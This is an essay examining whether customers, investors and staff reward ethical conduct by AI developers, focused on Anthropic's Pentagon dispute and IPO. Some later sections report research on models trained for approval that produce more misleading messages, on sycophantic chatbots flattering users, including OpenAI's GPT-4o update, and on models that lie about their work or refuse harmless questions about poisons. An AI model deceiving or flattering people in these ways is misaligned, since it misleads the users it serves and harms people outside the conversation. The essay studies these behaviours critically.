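Digiday suggests that the $200 million contract Anthropic gave up may turn out to be Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years. As a rough calculation, if Claude kept gaining an extra 76,000 downloads a day for a month, it would add about 2.3 million. If 5% of those people paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would collect about $27 million. The surge would have to be more than seven times as large, or last much longer, to match the contract.

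The 5% is a guess, and the calculation leaves out users recommending Claude at work, which may be the most valuable thing they do. Anthropic describes individual users in its prospectus as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" for sales to organisations, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If one new user in ten thousand persuaded an employer to spend $1 million a year, the 2.3 million downloads would bring in about $230 million a year. The case for a large earned advantage therefore depends on whether the people who downloaded Claude in March changed what their employers bought.

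Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, has the most relevant data on that. The share of its AI-buying customers that used Anthropic nearly doubled in a year, but most of that year came before the refusal. Since 56% of these customers used Anthropic and 84% used OpenAI, at least 40% must have used both. Many businesses were adding a second supplier instead of switching as the hospitals did, so OpenAI could keep most of its business customers while Anthropic grew quickly.

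The contract was also small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 was taking in $200 million roughly every 26 hours. Refusing the contract was therefore easier than it would have been for a small developer, or for Anthropic two years earlier. The wider ban on defence work could cost Anthropic more, and the company warned investors about it.

### What lasted

Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly after the dispute. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, and $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year. Those figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second.

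| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $11.5 billion | About 140% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which began four weeks after the Pentagon's formal notice, so the designation clearly did not cripple the company. App downloads could not directly explain nearly that much growth. Two clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue, so a decision at either company can matter more than the choices of millions of chatbot users.

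Growth of 47% in three months would still be extraordinary in most industries, but market selection depends on how fast a company grows relative to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. By then, OpenAI's release of a strong model seems to have mattered more to buyers than its contract with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

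His other explanations for the slowdown were that users disliked several of Anthropic's models, that business customers objected to one of its data storage rules, and that demand may be seasonal. None of these explanations was that buyers had stopped caring about ethics, but a fading reaction to the Pentagon dispute would look much the same in the revenue figures. Anthropic also went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third, which leaves it less profit to pay for ethical conduct that earns nothing. It can still use investors' money for this, as it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

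### Other reasons to buy Claude

Demand for software development tools could explain Anthropic's growth instead. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) names Claude Code, a coding tool, as a key driver. Companies can find it useful whatever they think of the Pentagon. A 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found that businesses chose models mainly for performance. It also found that only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier.

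Price should have worked against Anthropic. An early investor told Axios in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and a consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on it in one month. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for something about Claude, but the accounts don't show whether a customer paid more for better code or for ethical reasons.

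The effect of publicity is harder to separate from the effect of ethics, because the refusal produced both. Millions of people heard of Claude for the first time when the president attacked the company that makes it. Some may have downloaded it out of curiosity and stayed because it worked well. The refusal would have attracted these users as an advertisement would, and not because they thought the refusal was ethical. Apptopia estimates that Claude was already retaining more of its users, with the share who left falling from 55% to 36% between August and February.

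Politics may also explain part of the reaction. QuitGPT began as a protest against a donation, and some users may have chosen Claude mainly because Trump had attacked Anthropic. Customers with the opposite politics might reward a developer for accepting the same contract. Many Americans also had a selfish reason to favour a company that refused to help the government watch them, just as the hospitals feared for their own records. Anthropic refused both surveillance and autonomous weapons, so nobody can tell how many customers it would have gained by refusing the weapons alone.

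### A safety rule that customers disliked

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts to its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, and their answers for 30 days to detect people using the models for cyberattacks. The company promised to use the data only for safety, and not for training, but many business customers objected, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports.

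OpenAI announced in August that it would offer customers a service that kept no data. Less than a month later, Anthropic said it was replacing its data retention rule. Under the new system, which it began introducing in November, customers still have to keep the data for 30 days but can store it on their own servers. Anthropic runs occasional automated checks for signs of an attack and gets an alert if they find any, but it can't read the data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

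These real customers resisted a measure meant to protect other people, out of the same concern for privacy that drove the hospitals away from a careless developer. Catching a cyberattack benefits its victims most, and they may have no dealings with Anthropic, while Anthropic's customers bear the risk that someone will misuse or steal the stored data. Their objection wasn't necessarily selfish, since keeping customers' data private is ethical conduct too. But to monitor misuse, Anthropic had to find a method customers would accept, and its main rival gained a selling point by not monitoring in the same way.

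The episode is more encouraging than if Anthropic had simply dropped the rule. Anthropic says it spent hundreds of hours working with customers on the replacement, which it provides at no charge. If the automated checks work as well as the old rule, pressure from customers will have produced a less burdensome safeguard. If they work less well, outsiders have lost some protection. Customers can't easily tell which has happened.

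When Anthropic released new models in September, it also advertised that users would see 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. At about the same time, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its own new model might slow or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that Anthropic, though known for caution, sounded the more commercially friendly of the two. Fewer interventions could mean fewer false alarms, which would not reduce safety. Either way, both announcements imply that customers see safeguards mainly as a potential obstacle.

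### Evidence that would settle the question

The coffee experiment described earlier worked because the researchers changed only the label. A similar test for AI would offer customers the same model but tell only a randomly chosen group that its developer had refused the Pentagon's terms. Any difference in sales between the groups would come from the description. Developers routinely test website changes on random groups of users, so they could run this experiment cheaply, though they might not publish a disappointing result.

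Researchers could also study the managers who choose AI systems for companies. They would show each manager pairs of imaginary models that differ at random in price, accuracy and the developer's conduct, and ask which the manager would buy. The answers let them estimate how much each feature affects the choice:

value of a model to the buyer = a × accuracy + b × good conduct − c × price

Suppose a survey asks managers to choose between AI models that differ in price and in whether the developer has refused a harmful contract. Let b be how much a refusal raises a model's appeal, and c how much each extra $100,000 in price lowers it. The most a manager would pay for the refusal is then b / c, in units of $100,000. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.5, the manager would pay up to $40,000 more for the ethical developer's model, or 4% of a $1 million contract. Because the choices are hypothetical, the survey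 would probably overstate what the same managers would spend.

Companies could use records they already hold to measure how long the effect lasted. Anthropic could compare people who subscribed in the week after the refusal with people who subscribed a month earlier. If 60% of each group were still paying after six months, the refusal would have brought in customers as loyal as the earlier ones. If only 20% of the first group remained, most of the surge would have been a brief protest.

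Ramp could check whether firms that first bought Claude in March and April cut their spending on OpenAI, and whether more firms did so than in January. Comparing places with different politics would help separate support for ethical limits from opposition to Trump. Because Google was not at the centre of the dispute, comparing Claude with Gemini would help separate the effect of the refusal from the general growth in chatbot use.

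### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and told investors on the cover that it is a public benefit corporation. It therefore has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

In its S-1 risk factors, Anthropic describes safety partly as a cost. The company said that its fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). So the refusal that won over many chatbot users might put off some corporate buyers. A company that has defence contracts or fears a quarrel with the government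 has a practical reason to avoid a supplier on the Pentagon's list, even if it admires the supplier's refusal.

Anthropic also disclosed in its S-1 filing that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. The filing also mentions the company's rule on storing customers' data as a risk.

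These warnings don't show that safety has lost Anthropic money overall. A company going public has to list what might go wrong, and it has a legal incentive to list too much, because investors may sue over a danger it left out. About 94 pages of the document describe risks, including a catastrophe caused by AI. Mowshowitz still thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic's managers did not expect most investors to pay extra for caution.

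### How investors responded

Anthropic went public on 19 November. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but strong demand allowed it to sell about 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX initially raised in its June flotation. Anthropic also raised $26 billion from a group of technology companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei told investors that day that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

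Anthropic's well-known commitment to safety did not stop it from raising money on a huge scale, but it is less clear whether the commitment helped. The investors and analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) talk about sales to businesses, the share price and the fear of missing out. The technology companies that invested separately include Nvidia, AMD and Google. These three sell chips or computing power to AI developers, so they would gain from Anthropic's growth even if they had no interest in its ethics.

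Even a slight preference among investors would be worth a lot. If Anthropic's reputation had raised the offer price by 1%, the company and its selling shareholders would have received about $800 million more, four times the value of the Pentagon contract. If fear of safety delays had lowered the price by 1%, they would have received that much less. Nobody can measure an effect that small from the share price, because analysts' valuations of the company differed by far more than 1%. Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, while another firm expected $155 within two years.

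The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day 17% above the offer price. They later fell below $83 as investors worried about spending across the AI industry, then rebounded (finanzen.at, *Prediction*, 2026).

A more direct test came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies.

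The share price rose by 15.9% that day, from $91.88 to $106.45, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, and reached $121.04 on 3 December. If investors had thought the delay would badly damage the business, the price should have fallen. But other news could also explain the rise. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its main indexes, which obliges some funds to buy the shares, and an analyst had published a high estimate of future revenue. MarketBeat listed the delay as bad news.

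Economists usually handle this problem by estimating how a share normally moves with the market and subtracting that from its movement on the day:

unexplained return = actual return − b × market return

Here b measures how strongly the share tends to follow the market. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, far too few to estimate b, and the method can't separate the effects of two pieces of company news that arrive on the same day. At most, the price suggests that a six-week delay didn't alarm investors enough to outweigh the good news. That matters to premise 2 because a developer that can slow down without losing its investors has a lower safety cost than many people assumed.

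### Staff

Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits in its dispute with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's Pentagon deal. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job, and most of OpenAI's staff stayed.

In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was almost 11 to 1. About 80% of Anthropic's staff were still at the company after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

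Gaps like these can arise without any preference for ethics. Suppose one company has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and every engineer has a 2% chance of moving to the other company. The larger company would lose about 60 people and gain about 20, a ratio of three to one, although nobody prefers either employer. A fast-growing company also has more jobs to offer. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its staff as Anthropic did, even though early that year Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

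Pay also complicates the comparison. When Meta offered some researchers enormous sums in the summer of 2025, Dario Amodei said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, and he credited their belief in Anthropic's mission. They also owned shares in Anthropic, which investors had valued at about $61.5 billion that March. At the offer price in November 2026, the company's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. New shares had diluted the employees' stakes, but staying still made many of them rich. Burbano's experiments avoided this problem by asking workers for the lowest pay they would accept. An equivalent study of AI researchers would compare the offers each person received from several laboratories with the one they took.

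If a developer's mission does attract researchers, the advantage could be unusually valuable in AI, where a few people can affect the quality of a model that earns billions. It might also sustain itself for a while, since better researchers can build better models, which can win customers who care nothing about ethics. But researchers can leave if they come to doubt the company, and they are harder to keep through advertising alone because they see from inside how the company behaves.

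### Start-ups

Evidence from smaller AI companies links ethical principles to partners and investors more than to customers. James Bessen, Stephen Michael Impink and Robert Seamans surveyed AI start-ups and reported in 2022 that 58% had ethical principles for AI, almost the same share as in Impink's later survey of 376 firms. Start-ups that shared data with large technology companies, or had already raised money from institutional investors, were more likely to have such principles.

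Large partners and investors may demand principles before they will deal with a young company. The principles then bring the kind of earned advantage Frank described, where other firms offer better terms to a company they trust. But a start-up that has attracted such partners is also likely to be older and better organised, with lawyers who write policies of every kind. Both explanations fit the survey's results, because the survey compares different firms at one time instead of following the same firms before and after they adopted principles.

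Some of the start-ups had discarded training data or turned down business because of their principles. They were more likely to have done so if they shared data with large technology companies or had dealt with Europe's privacy law. They may have learned how to handle such decisions by dealing with the law, or the law may have made carelessness more expensive. A start-up that discards data because it fears a fine is just obeying the law. It gives up something its competitors can keep only when it could lawfully have used the data.

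## Which kinds of good conduct AI buyers notice and want

A company that buys an AI model to process invoices soon learns whether the model follows instructions. But it has no way to learn whether the developer has protected its next model from theft, and would gain little from knowing. Premise 4 of the selection argument, that the advantage comes from conduct and not its appearance, is therefore more plausible for conduct that buyers can see and benefit from.

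| | Buyers can see it | Buyers can't easily see it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers benefit | Following instructions reliably | Honesty that users dislike |
| Mainly other people benefit | Refusing to help with cyberattacks and other misuse | Keeping unreleased models secure |

A lawyer who asks an AI for a 200-word summary of a contract can count the words and check the summary against the contract. Developers compete hard on this kind of reliability, but a developer interested only in immediate profit would provide most of it anyway, so it barely counts as ethical conduct.

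If a novelist's manuscript isn't ready, she benefits from a chatbot telling her so before agents reject it. But she can't easily tell honest criticism from bad judgement, or deserved praise from flattery, so she may prefer a chatbot that praises her book.

Users notice protection against misuse mainly when it gets in their way. When a model refuses to examine malicious code for a security engineer, the engineer sees the refusal but not the attacks that the same rule prevented. Most of the people it protected will never know about those attacks either. The security of unreleased models is even harder to notice. For example, Claude's users had no reason to notice when Anthropic paused training to improve its defences against theft.

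### The case that safety pays for itself

Some alignment researchers argue that a technique developed to make AI safer can also make it more useful, so that even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt it.

Their main example is training from human feedback. A language model first learns to predict text, which leaves it knowledgeable but hard to direct. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with more questions. People then compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. In the same year, Anthropic found that the training lowered its small models'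 scores on standard tests but raised its large models' scores or left them unchanged. Developers copied the technique because it made better products, and all the leading ones now use some version of it.

Critics reply that this training teaches a model two different things: to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose buyers would give the untrained model 50 points out of 100, a version trained only to be helpful 80, and a version trained to do both 77. The safer version scores 27 points more than the untrained model, but no competitor is going to sell the untrained model. A developer is choosing between the two trained versions, so adding refusals lowers the score by 3 points. While training its 2022 model, OpenAI told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness.

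Some techniques may pass even this stricter comparison. OpenAI reported in 2024 that models trained to reason about its safety rules before answering resisted more attempts to trick them and refused fewer harmless requests. Buyers benefit from the fewer refusals, while outsiders benefit from the resistance to tricks. A developer would therefore have a selfish reason to adopt such a technique, but the safest design for a much more capable system may not also be the cheapest.

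Rinehart attributes the fall in misalignment scores during 2025 to competition and, in part, to better measurement. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called the automated auditor Petri the first alignment metric his team could "hill-climb on", meaning they could make a change, check the score and keep whatever helped. Rinehart also borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies learn what is safe mostly by correcting mistakes, because they can seldom predict them.

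The falling scores show that competition did not stop developers from improving their models, but it is less clear that buyers caused the improvement. Easy measurement, pressure from staff or fear of regulation could have had the same effect. Rinehart treats xAI as the exception, even though it was selling to many of the same customers. Wildavsky's process also depends on somebody noticing the mistakes. Customers notice when a model gets an invoice wrong, but not when it would have helped a stranger attack a power station.

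### Whether aligned AI is like ethical coffee

Alignment researchers have also debated whether a developer that could prove its AI was aligned would win customers. One sceptic expected only a modest rise in sales, like the one that follows an ethical label on ordinary goods. A supporter of the idea answered that the comparison was wrong, because coffee drinkers gain nothing when growers are better paid, but customers would gain from an AI that didn't work against them.

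The sceptic pointed out that hardly any customers seemed to care when OpenAI's safety team broke up. The supporter replied that customers had no selfish reason to care yet. The sceptic also doubted that more than 500 people could check a technical proof of alignment. The supporter said everyone else could rely on a government institute or regulator, as people already do with other complicated products.

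In 2025 the sceptic became more doubtful because several companies had released models that plainly lied about their work, and customers complained but kept using them. He had switched to these models himself because they were more capable. The supporter agreed that this was evidence against consumer pressure. They also discussed a model that behaves well in everyday use but pursues other aims when it matters. Buyers would have no bad experiences to learn from, so the case would be much more like coffee. The supporter still thought buyers might worry if researchers had caught similar models carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory.

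Even a worried buyer may not pay much extra for a safer system. Suppose a company lets an AI system manage its accounts and believes there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that the system will steal $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000 a year. If the company is indifferent to risk, it will pay up to $5,000 more for a system that would never steal, which is 0.5% of a $1 million contract. A cautious company would pay more, but neither price would account for harm the system might do to others.

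### Models trained to win customers

The buyer of an AI system sometimes gains when it misleads somebody else. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small open models, Qwen and Llama, learned to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would beat a competitor's. Some writers use the name Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that makes everyone worse off.

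For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for a product from its Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, each given its own personality and played by another AI model, read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. The table uses a second version of the training, in which the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated the process with voters, using candidates' biographies as the source, and with social media users, using news articles. Another AI model checked each message against its source for false or misleading claims.

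| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

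Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Election messages also used more populist language, and social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts attracted more support while containing less disinformation.

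The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off look larger than it was. The share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the paper reports as a 188.6% increase. The paper's summary also pairs some gains with rises in deception that came from a different model or training method.

Deception also explains little of the models' success. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misled customers rose by about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch won a contest it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, that would add less than 0.2 points to the share of contests won, which rose by 5.9 points. By the same calculation, deception explains at most 1.6 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's social media posts. Most of the deception seems to have been a side effect of training for approval. A seller that looked for the misleading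 pitches could probably remove them and keep nearly all the extra sales.

The customers saw only the pitches, so they had no way to know that the claim about silicone was made up. El and Zou checked one of their results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But none of these people received a product, so they couldn't find out that it had been misdescribed, return it and tell their friends. A seller who lied this way would lose repeat customers, a penalty missing from the experiment. The penalty would be smaller for a false election message, because voters may never discover that it is false.

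### Flattery

Flattery can persist longer than a false sales pitch, because the people it misleads may never want their money back. AI models tend to flatter users and agree with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

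To learn how flattery affects people, the researchers asked 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half of them talked to a version with instructions to treat their actions as justified, and half to a version with instructions to treat their actions as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, those with the flattering version gave higher ratings to

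- how far they had been in the right (25% higher)
- the quality of the chatbot's answers (9% higher)
- how likely they were to use it again for similar questions (13% higher).

They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The people they had quarrelled with had no part in choosing the product, but were less likely to get an apology because of it.

Participants didn't seem to recognise the flattery, since they described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In an expanded version of the study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery influenced them just as much. A warning label saying only that AI wrote the answer is therefore unlikely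 to help.

These results probably overstate how much customers dislike honesty. The critical chatbot was instructed to call the participant's actions unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which is harsher than a tactful friend would be, and the study had no neutral version. The 13% is also a difference in ratings on a seven-point scale after one conversation, so it doesn't mean that a flattering chatbot would keep 13% more customers. Someone who loses a friend after following a flattering chatbot's advice might stop using it, or might go back to it for comfort.

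Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because flattery attracts users and developers train models on what users like. OpenAI had already discovered how such training could make a model flatter its users.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to steer the model away from flattery. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

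OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correctness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It then gave the new version to a small group of users, who liked it. Four employees said that users were also more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times.

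Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt something was wrong, but the company's pre-release checks included no specific test for flattery. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and users' approval, and it released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It promised to block future releases over problems such as deception and flattery, even when tests with users looked good.

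The episode is weak evidence of a market correcting itself, even though OpenAI responded to public complaints within days. Before the release, the company's best evidence about its customers' preferences favoured the flattering version. The reversal also came too soon for cancelled subscriptions to have been the main reason. Public embarrassment and the company's own judgement probably mattered more, and neither would have led to a reversal if the flattery had been slightly less obvious.

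In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and many users objected. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, connects the anger with new software that chose which model answered each request. Other users missed GPT-4o itself. Altman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about it, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways", as Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

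They got back the ordinary GPT-4o, not the April update. But the ordinary version flattered people too, since the researchers had taken the flattering replies in their written scenarios from a GPT-4o model released in November 2024. Some users gave OpenAI other reasons for wanting it, saying they preferred its warmth and used it for creative work. The #keep4o community, which campaigned to save the model, rejected the charge of flattery and described GPT-4o as a "cognitive bridge" for people who needed its kind of support. A warm manner can be good for users, and customers who want it aren't necessarily asking to be misled. But a developer that measures only whether people come back can't tell whether they want warmth or flattery.

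Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI tightened its safeguards. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition. GPT-5 was not connecting with users emotionally, and the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities that month.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. More than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep it, and the company was facing several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned the model (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This understates its appeal, because most people used the free version of ChatGPT and couldn't choose it. If 5% of users had paid plans, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o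 did so. Most subscribers had still accepted a newer model, which OpenAI had by then made warmer. Strong demand for GPT-4o came from a small group, but in August that group had been large enough to make OpenAI reverse its decision to remove the model.

### When buyers can't check

When buyers almost never discover cheating, the condition for an honest reputation explained earlier fails, and they have to judge a developer by signs such as published principles, a careful tone or a long safety report. These signs are informative only if careless developers find them hard to copy.

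Suppose half of all developers are careful, and all the careful ones publish a safety report. If 80% of the careless ones publish one too, the chance that a developer with a report is careful is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%

The report has raised the buyer's confidence that the developer is careful only from 50% to 56%. If the buyer would pay $100,000 more for a model from a developer it knew to be careful, the report is worth about $6,000 to the developer. If instead every careful developer passed an independent audit and only 10% of careless ones did, a developer that passed would have a 91% chance of being careful. Passing would then be worth about $41,000.

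A careless developer therefore has a strong reason to make audits easier to pass. Even a careful developer may spend more on what buyers see than on what protects people. If a developer can spend $1 million on either protection against model theft or a polished safety report, the report may bring in more business.

Visible caution can also be a poor sign of real caution. A model that refuses every question about poisons looks careful, but it is useless to a parent whose child has swallowed bleach. Another model might answer ordinary medical questions and still recognise a real attempt to make a weapon. Buyers can count refusals much more easily than they can judge whether each one was right.

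### Ratings and audits

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the leading developers. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta and xAI, received grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people. The experts relied on published information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they could grade what a developer disclosed more reliably than what it did in private.

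No published study appears to have measured whether these grades affect sales. Shifts in chatbot use between companies give little sign that they do. In the months around the December edition, Google's Gemini gained far more of the US market than Claude, although Google's grade was lower. But Gemini also benefited from Google's other products, which could hide a small effect of the grades.

Ratings can work when customers see them while choosing and benefit from what the ratings measure. In 1998 restaurants in Los Angeles County began displaying hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that customers became more responsive to hygiene and that restaurants' inspection scores improved. But Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) re-examined the evidence and found no convincing sign that the grades had reduced food poisoning. Restaurants may have learned to do well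 in inspections without making their food much safer.

An AI rating could show users how much a chatbot flatters them, much as a hygiene grade shows diners how clean a restaurant is. That would move honesty from the right-hand column of the first table to the left, and some users would then choose a more honest chatbot. But no rating can move conduct from the bottom row to the top, so even a perfect score for security against theft would attract mainly buyers who care about protecting other people.

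Audits can reveal more than ratings based on published documents, because an auditor can test models and look at internal records. Their value depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the firms that measured their pollution, and these firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when actual pollution was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

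The factories cleaned up because the audit results went to a regulator that could fine or close them, not to please their customers, who probably never saw the audits. Cheng and colleagues suggest similar audits for flattery, which regulators would require before a developer releases a model. A developer would then have a reason to make its chatbot more honest even if users preferred the flattering one.

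## Whether rivals copy the ethical developer and whether it stays ethical

Anthropic hopes to change its rivals' conduct without waiting for a regulator to order it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that, in a race to the top, Anthropic would set an example of careful development and "market-like forces" would push other companies to follow it. He distinguished this from a race to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they want to hire the engineers who are drawn to careful practices. Published accounts of AI's risks also help outsiders judge every company.

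Amodei's main example is recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of something it does, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in doing the same. This can work even on rivals without scruples, as long as they want to hire the same people. Premise 3 of the selection argument allows for this kind of copying.

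Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. That would help the practice spread, though a rival that noticed its mistake might drop the practice.

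### The spread of safety frameworks

The best-documented case of possible copying involves safety frameworks, documents in which developers explain which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and its main American rivals later published their own.

| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | Nearest government summit on AI |
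|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | | Bletchley Park, six weeks later |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Bletchley Park, seven weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Seoul, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Paris, one week later |

These dates fit copying, but they also fit pressure from governments. Before the Bletchley Park summit, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and Amazon, Microsoft and xAI (with a draft) published theirs in the same month. Companies that were copying Anthropic to win recruits or customers would have had no reason to publish at the same time.

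OpenAI's framework is better evidence of copying. OpenAI published it with no summit approaching, only three months after Anthropic published its own, and used the same basic idea of requiring stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, was also promoting that idea, so OpenAI may not have taken it from Anthropic.

Anthropic may also have influenced Meta indirectly, because governments could more easily ask companies for frameworks once one company had written one and stayed in business. Such influence would support Amodei's wider theory, which includes better public oversight, but it wouldn't show that the market rewards ethical conduct.

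Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York have since passed laws that require frameworks. A developer that publishes a framework in California is now obeying the law, so nobody can tell whether it would have published one anyway.

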